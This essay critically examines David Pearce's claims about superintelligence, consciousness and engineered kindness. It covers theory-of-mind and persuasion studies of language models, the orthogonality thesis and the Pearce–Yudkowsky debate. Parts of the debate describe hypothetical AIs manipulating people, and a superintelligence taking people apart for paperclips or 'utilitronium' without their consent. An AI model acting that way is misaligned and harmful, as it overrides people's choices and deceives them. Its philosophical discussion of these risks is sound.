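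### How well AI reads minds

Language models now do well on written tests of mind-reading. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2025) gave models and adults short stories followed by true-or-false statements about what the characters thought. The hardest statements had six nested levels, much like Pearce's own example. On these, GPT-4, a 2023 model, got 93% right and the adults got 82%.

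*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against 56% for the people in the original studies. A typical question describes an emotional situation, and the test-taker has to identify the best response.

High scores on written tests can mislead, because a model may have seen similar questions in training. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested models on new stories. In one, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps, not knowing that they are mouldy. Models usually answered correctly that she was unaware of the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would pay for the can. So a model can answer a question about someone's beliefs and still fail to use the answer to predict what that person will do.

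Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, live conversation, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. People debated online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some basic personal facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Pearce expected rogue AI to be vulnerable to the "low cunning" of humans, but this result suggests that AI may instead have the advantage. However, these were brief encounters between strangers, and understanding a friend over many years may be harder.

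### How well AI handles the physical world

Pearce wrote that navigating a hostile environment would leave the fastest classical supercomputer "grinding away until Doomsday". He compared a clumsy robot dog with a bumblebee, which does far more with a brain the size of a sesame seed.

AI can now generate convincing worlds. Google DeepMind's *Genie 3* (2025) turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in, at 24 frames a second. At its release, the scenes stayed consistent for a few minutes. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce argues that a video game's screen shows only separate pixels, which the player's mind binds together. This is a fair reply to *Genie 3* as well.

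That reply works less well against machines that act. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot footage. The model predicted the results of possible movements, which allowed robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. The model therefore does part of what Pearce thinks a world-simulation is for.

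Driverless taxis deal with a much less predictable setting. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo. The cars also have laser sensors and detailed maps that humans lack, but they cope with cyclists, roadworks and pedestrians in real time using classical computers.

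Robots are weaker at household chores. The company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that its robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it still made mistakes. It did better when its training covered more homes, which suggests that robots lag behind chatbots partly because training data is scarce. It's hard to see why more examples would help if robots were failing for lack of unified experience.

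Pearce told Vinding that engineers can use "workarounds" for a computer's inability to bind. If the workarounds are good enough, they undermine his claim about what computers can do. Pearce allowed for this possibility in 2012, when he wrote that his argument for the superiority of biological intelligence "isn't decisive" and that people might train neural networks to do such things.

### Could a computer be conscious?

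None of this evidence shows that computers feel anything. Randal Koene, whose chapter follows Pearce's in *Singularity Hypotheses*, thinks they could. When you hold a rock, he says, your skin and eyes send signals to your brain, and your experience of the rock consists of what the brain does with them. He thinks a machine that did the same processing would have the same experience. He compares this to a Macintosh running a Commodore 64 program by imitating the older computer. This is functionalism, the view that a system with the right organisation has experiences whatever it is made of.

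Pearce answers with a comparison to chess. You can replay every move of a Garry Kasparov game from its written record, but you can't tell what the pieces felt like to the touch, or whether he was playing online without physical pieces. Pearce accuses functionalists of assuming that the brain's finer physical details don't matter. That criticism is fair, but he has no evidence that the quantum details do matter.

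David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), argues for functionalism rather than just assuming it. He imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. You would go on behaving normally and saying that colours looked vivid. If your experience were fading, you would be badly wrong about your own mind while reasoning perfectly well, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

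Pearce can reply that no classical chip would respond exactly as a neuron does. He suspects that digital computers will never reproduce everything a conscious brain can do. If a digital copy of a brain behaved normally, it would be strong evidence against his view, but nobody has made such a copy, even of an insect's brain. However, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulates the wiring of a fruit fly's brain with very simple model neurons and no quantum effects. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

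The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that computers can be conscious, but his argument doesn't rely on quantum physics. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his account, the brain's basic function is to keep the body alive, and feelings are part of how it does this. A computer has no body to keep alive, so making it more intelligent wouldn't make it conscious. Pearce makes the related point that our most intense experiences, such as agony and panic, are also among the most ancient, while we barely feel abstract thought.

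In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) take functionalism as a working assumption and derive fourteen indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. One is a "global workspace", a limited store of information that all parts of the system can use. They judge that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but see no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. They examine how a system works rather than its output, because a language model trained on human writing will produce text about feelings whether or not it has any.

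Pearce would not accept the indicators as evidence, because his theory rules out a unified mind on any classical computer, even one that had all fourteen. He allows that a quantum computer could one day be conscious.

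## Would more intelligent minds also be kinder?

Pearce thinks people are more dangerous than AI as long as human nature stays the same. In his account, evolution shaped men to hunt and fight, and it left everyone with some tendency to harm anybody who isn't their identical twin. He doesn't think genes determine behavior, and he accepts that everyday violence has declined. But people with these instincts now have nuclear and biological weapons, and he expects them to become easier to make.

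Pearce doesn't estimate the size of either danger. The wars of the twentieth century show that people kill on a huge scale, but they are weak evidence that people will kill everyone, because even the Second World War killed only about 3% of the world's population. The philosopher Toby Ord gave personal estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and his ranking was the reverse of Pearce's. He put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The two dangers overlap, because rivalry between people is one reason a company or a state might build a dangerous AI in a hurry.

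### Three ways to make people kinder

Pearce begins with MDMA, or ecstasy, which makes people feel affectionate towards almost everyone. He thinks a safe version that never wore off could make violence unthinkable. But the existing drug wears off quickly and may damage the brain cells that release serotonin, and he doubts that people want to drug each other from early childhood.

MDMA also complicates the view that kindness comes from understanding. Cédric Hysek and colleagues gave it to 32 volunteers in a 2014 trial. The volunteers felt more empathy, and the men made more generous choices, but the drug made the volunteers worse at recognising fear, anger and sadness in faces.

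Pearce's second candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. He points out that people with extra oxytocin would be easy for others to exploit, and that closer bonds within a group can mean more hostility to outsiders. He also worries that a "high oxytocin, low testosterone" civilisation would make slower progress in mathematics and physics.

It's also doubtful that oxytocin makes people more trusting. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a game in which they could hand money to a stranger, who might return a share. Of the 29 who inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over everything, compared with 6 of the 29 who inhaled a placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues ran a study with 677 men and found no effect under the conditions that copied the original. The economist Ernst Fehr worked on both studies.

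Pearce has more hope for mirror-touch synaesthesia. People with this condition feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched, and some also feel pain when they see an injury. About 1.6% of people have it, according to a 2009 study by Michael Banissy and colleagues. Pearce suggests engineering a stronger and more general version into everyone, which he says would make deliberate cruelty "in effect, biologically impossible".

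The evidence that people with the condition are more empathetic is mixed. Banissy and Jamie Ward found in 2007 that ten of them reported stronger emotional reactions to other people than a comparison group did, but were no better at working out what others were thinking. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested 46 women with the condition in 2016, some of them autistic, and found no heightened empathy. Ward's group used a new screening test in 2018 and again found a link with some aspects of empathy but not others. These studies rely heavily on questionnaires and measure how people feel rather than how well they treat anyone. Pearce's engineered version would be far stronger than the natural condition, so the studies don't rule it out, but they give little reason to expect it to work.

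Pearce also considers brain scanners that would let people share each other's thoughts directly. He expects this to go badly at first, because so many of our thoughts about each other are unkind. He says most relationships would collapse unless everyone was permanently "loved-up".

Pearce calls timescale the biggest problem with all these proposals. Many religious and conservative people would refuse enhancement for themselves and their children, so he expects centuries of political compromise and perhaps catastrophic wars. Electing only women might reduce the violence in the meantime, but he doesn't find that plausible.

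### From understanding pain to relieving it

Pearce's larger claim is that a mind with complete understanding would be kind because of what it understood. The chapter never sets the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone's pain is an objective fact about the world, as much as the mass of an electron is.
2. The badness of pain is part of what pain is. Pearce doubts that "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" even makes sense.
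3. A mind that fully represents someone's pain feels how bad it is, and this moves it to stop the pain.
4. A full-spectrum superintelligence fully represents every point of view, without favouring its own.
5. It will therefore act to relieve all the suffering it can reach.

In the third step, Pearce uses his comparison with pulling your hand out of a fire. You do that without first working out a moral theory, and he thinks a superintelligence would respond to other people's pain just as directly.

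Pearce doesn't think ordinary self-interest leads people to want universal happiness. Everyone may want to be happy, but he notes that some people, such as Genghis Khan, don't want happiness for everyone. He thinks we put ourselves first because we can't feel what others feel.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, may be an exception to the second step. They say they feel pain but don't mind it, and some smile when a doctor pricks them. Pearce could reply that what they feel isn't really suffering, and his argument requires only that suffering is bad, not that all pain is.

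The conclusion conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence helps an agent predict the results of its actions, while its goal determines which result it prefers, so it can learn to predict better without changing its preference.

Pearce accepts something like the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, for machines that feel nothing. He rejects it only for minds that know what bliss and misery feel like. So even if his argument is right, it gives no reason to think an unfeeling AI would be safe, and he thinks that is the only kind of AI a digital computer can run.

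### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In 2013 Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this on the web forum LessWrong, in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ*, a guide to theories of rational choice. One example in the guide was Jane, a woman who wants a burger. Pearce, who is vegan, objected to treating her as a model of rationality. He said the cow's wish not to have its throat cut is much stronger than Jane's wish for a burger, and that she ignores it only because she can't feel it. Pearce called each person's sense of being at the centre of the world an illusion that helped our ancestors' genes to spread, and said a perfectly rational agent would correct for it.

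Yudkowsky replied that Jane could know all about the cow, believe nothing false, and still choose whatever got her the most burgers. He gave the example of a paperclip maximiser, which would predict how many paperclips each possible action led to and take the action with the highest number. It would use the same test to decide whether to rewrite its own code. If it had to understand suffering to manipulate people, it would, and it would even understand why philosophers write papers about consciousness. But it wouldn't care about the suffering, because it would choose actions only by how many paperclips they led to. Yudkowsky said that he knew exactly why the villain of his own novel wanted to kill people, and that knowing this didn't make him want to kill anyone.

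Pearce thought this machine would be missing one of the most basic facts about the world, what agony is like. If it somehow found out, he couldn't see how its goal would survive, because he thought anyone who isn't disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. He compared the machine to an inventor working on perpetual motion, who would give up after learning the second law of thermodynamics.

Another commenter suggested comparing the machine instead to a microchip designer who could learn about Cubism but has no reason to. This comparison is better because the inventor doesn't know a fact that makes his project impossible, whereas a machine can make any number of paperclips without knowing how pain feels.

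Yudkowsky also objected to Pearce's use of the word "know". Knowledge normally narrows down what the world might be like, which lets you predict it. If a machine could predict everything that a suffering person would say and do, nothing it later learned about suffering would surprise it. Pearce could call this machine ignorant only if knowing about a feeling required being moved by it. Yudkowsky pointed out that by this standard Pearce couldn't know what it was like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser unless he wanted to make paperclips above all else.

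Other commenters also argued that if understanding pain would oblige the machine to prevent it, then understanding a love of paperclips should oblige us to make them. Pearce answered that the cases differ because he saw no evidence of any felt value other than pleasure and pain. You could make someone worship paperclips by linking paperclips to their brain's reward centres, but they would really be after the pleasure, which could be attached to anything else. He also conceded that if a shortage of paperclips caused a machine superhuman anguish, that anguish should take priority over human despair, which implies that a mind with full understanding might side with the paperclip maximiser against us.

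One commenter gave psychopaths as a counterexample, since they can tell very well when people are suffering and use it to manipulate them. Pearce raises the same objection in his chapter and replies that psychopaths have a cognitive deficit, because they are even more convinced than the rest of us that they are the centre of the world. He adds that by posthuman standards we may all be "quasi-sociopaths". The commenter complained that Pearce was ruling out any counterexample by definition.

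A 2013 brain-imaging study suggests that psychopaths can feel what others feel but seldom do. Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands hurting or caressing each other. Brain areas that respond when a person is touched or feels an emotion were less active in the offenders than in 26 other men. But when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. Brain activity is only a rough guide to what someone is feeling, though.

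The discussion also considered whether a detailed enough simulation of a person in pain might itself be in pain. If so, a paperclip maximiser that ran one would contain real suffering. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely. But the simulation would only supply predictions, and the part of the machine that chose actions would still rank them by how many paperclips they produced.

### Where the argument breaks down

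Most of the dispute is about the third step of Pearce's argument, and depends on what it means to "represent" someone's pain. If it means having an accurate model of the pain, there's no reason to think that representing it moves anyone to stop it. If it means feeling the pain along with the urge to make it stop, the third step is much more plausible, but the fourth is harder to defend, because an AI could outthink us in science, strategy and persuasion without representing pain in that sense. Pearce can decline to call such an AI a full-spectrum superintelligence, but it would be no less dangerous.

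A mind that felt everyone's pain as its own would have a strong reason to relieve it, but might still decide that something else mattered more. People put up with their own pain when they run marathons or give blood.

A mind distressed by others' suffering might also look away instead of helping. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had women watch another woman who seemed to be getting electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. When the observers believed she was very unlike them, 7 out of 11 took her place if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 2 out of 11 did if they were free to leave. When they believed she was much like them, nearly all helped either way. So distress at the sight of suffering can be a reason to leave, and helping seems to depend on caring about the person as well.

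A biohacker could escape the pain of empathy even more easily by editing the empathy away. Pearce could say that, by his standard, this would make the biohacker less intelligent. But someone in constant pain on behalf of strangers might accept being less intelligent in exchange for relief.

Pearce admits that even mirror-touch synaesthetes could do harm, because they might misjudge how to help. He thinks a superintelligence wouldn't make such mistakes. In the exchange with Yudkowsky he was less sure, and said he didn't know what a superintelligence would want.

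### What a friendly superintelligence might do to us

Pearce uses "friendly" AI to mean AI that is good for every creature able to feel, whereas Yudkowsky means AI that is good for humans. Pearce says a superintelligence has no more reason to favour humans than to favour Aryans, and that it's unclear why a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to keep existing in our present form. It might rearrange a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel", which in his view wouldn't count as wantonly hurting them.

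Pearce thinks a superintelligence that followed classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, could feel obliged to convert all the matter it could reach into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible. This bliss would be nearly uniform, and he thinks uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, so the best outcome by this standard would include the extinction of intelligent life. A negative utilitarian would have no duty to create utilitronium once suffering had ended.

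Pearce distinguishes spreading utilitronium from wireheading, in which someone stimulates the pleasure centres of their own brain and loses interest in everything else. Wireheads don't try to convert others or raise children, so he expects natural selection to keep them rare. Natural selection wouldn't stop utilitronium in the same way, because a civilisation would spread it on purpose. Pearce doesn't say that a superintelligence would choose to do so. He isn't sure what kind of utilitronium would be best, since a few planet-sized minds having sublime experiences might be better than a vast number of tiny specks of bliss.

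If you want to go on living as you are, this future is much like the one Yudkowsky fears. In both, something far more powerful than you takes you apart and uses your atoms for its own purposes. The difference is that utilitronium, unlike paperclips, would feel wonderful. That fully makes up for the loss if happiness is equally valuable wherever it occurs, but much less so if happiness matters because it is good for particular people, who have their own plans and would want a choice.

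Pearce compares the end of humanity to children ceasing to exist when they grow up. But a child who grows up is still the same person. A superintelligence that rebuilt everyone without asking would also not be carrying out the abolitionist project, which aims to end only involuntary suffering.

### Would permanent happiness still be happiness?

Pearce prefers gradients of well-being, in which feelings still rise and fall but never become unpleasant. He thinks the low points could eventually be better than the best experiences anyone has today.

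In his reply to the chapter, Nourbakhsh objects that people who were permanently and profoundly happy would lose their happiness, because it would become "the drudgery that is a fact of life". Pearce doesn't answer him in the book, but the chapter contains most of an answer. Good fortune turns into drudgery because people drift back to their hedonic set-point, and Pearce wants to change that set-point. His gradients would also preserve contrast, since a good day would still feel better than a bad one. And misery doesn't seem to need happiness for comparison, because people who have been depressed for years keep suffering even if they forget what it's like to feel well.

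Nourbakhsh's remark that biohackers could make themselves perfectly happy with a "mediocre and buggy" upgrade is harder to answer. Someone who felt marvellous after a botched edit would have little reason to fix it. Gradients of well-being would help only if they were steep enough to make the person notice the fault and care about it.

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, comes fairly close to what Pearce has in mind. She was in her sixties when doctors noticed that she needed no painkillers after an operation on her hand. In 2019 geneticists reported that she was missing a stretch of DNA near FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule that affects both pain and mood. She got the lowest possible scores on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had worked, married and raised children without realising that she was unusual. But she was forgetful, and she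 sometimes didn't notice that she was burning herself until she smelled it.

Her life is evidence that a person in a country with good doctors can manage with very little pain or fear. But she is only one case, and nobody can be sure how much of her cheerfulness comes from the mutation. People who feel no pain because of changes in SCN9A can still grieve and worry, so removing physical pain wouldn't be enough for Pearce.

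A start-up called the Far Out Initiative hopes to reproduce Cameron's condition in both people and farm animals. Ana Moreno and colleagues reported in 2021 that a gene therapy had relieved pain in mice for months by reducing the activity of the mouse version of SCN9A, without cutting any DNA.

Wild animals would be much harder to reach. Pearce has proposed using gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population by making nearly all offspring inherit it, to make pain milder for whole species. But a wild animal that doesn't notice an injury is more likely to die of it. If the gene made animals less likely to survive, natural selection would favour any that were resistant to the drive.
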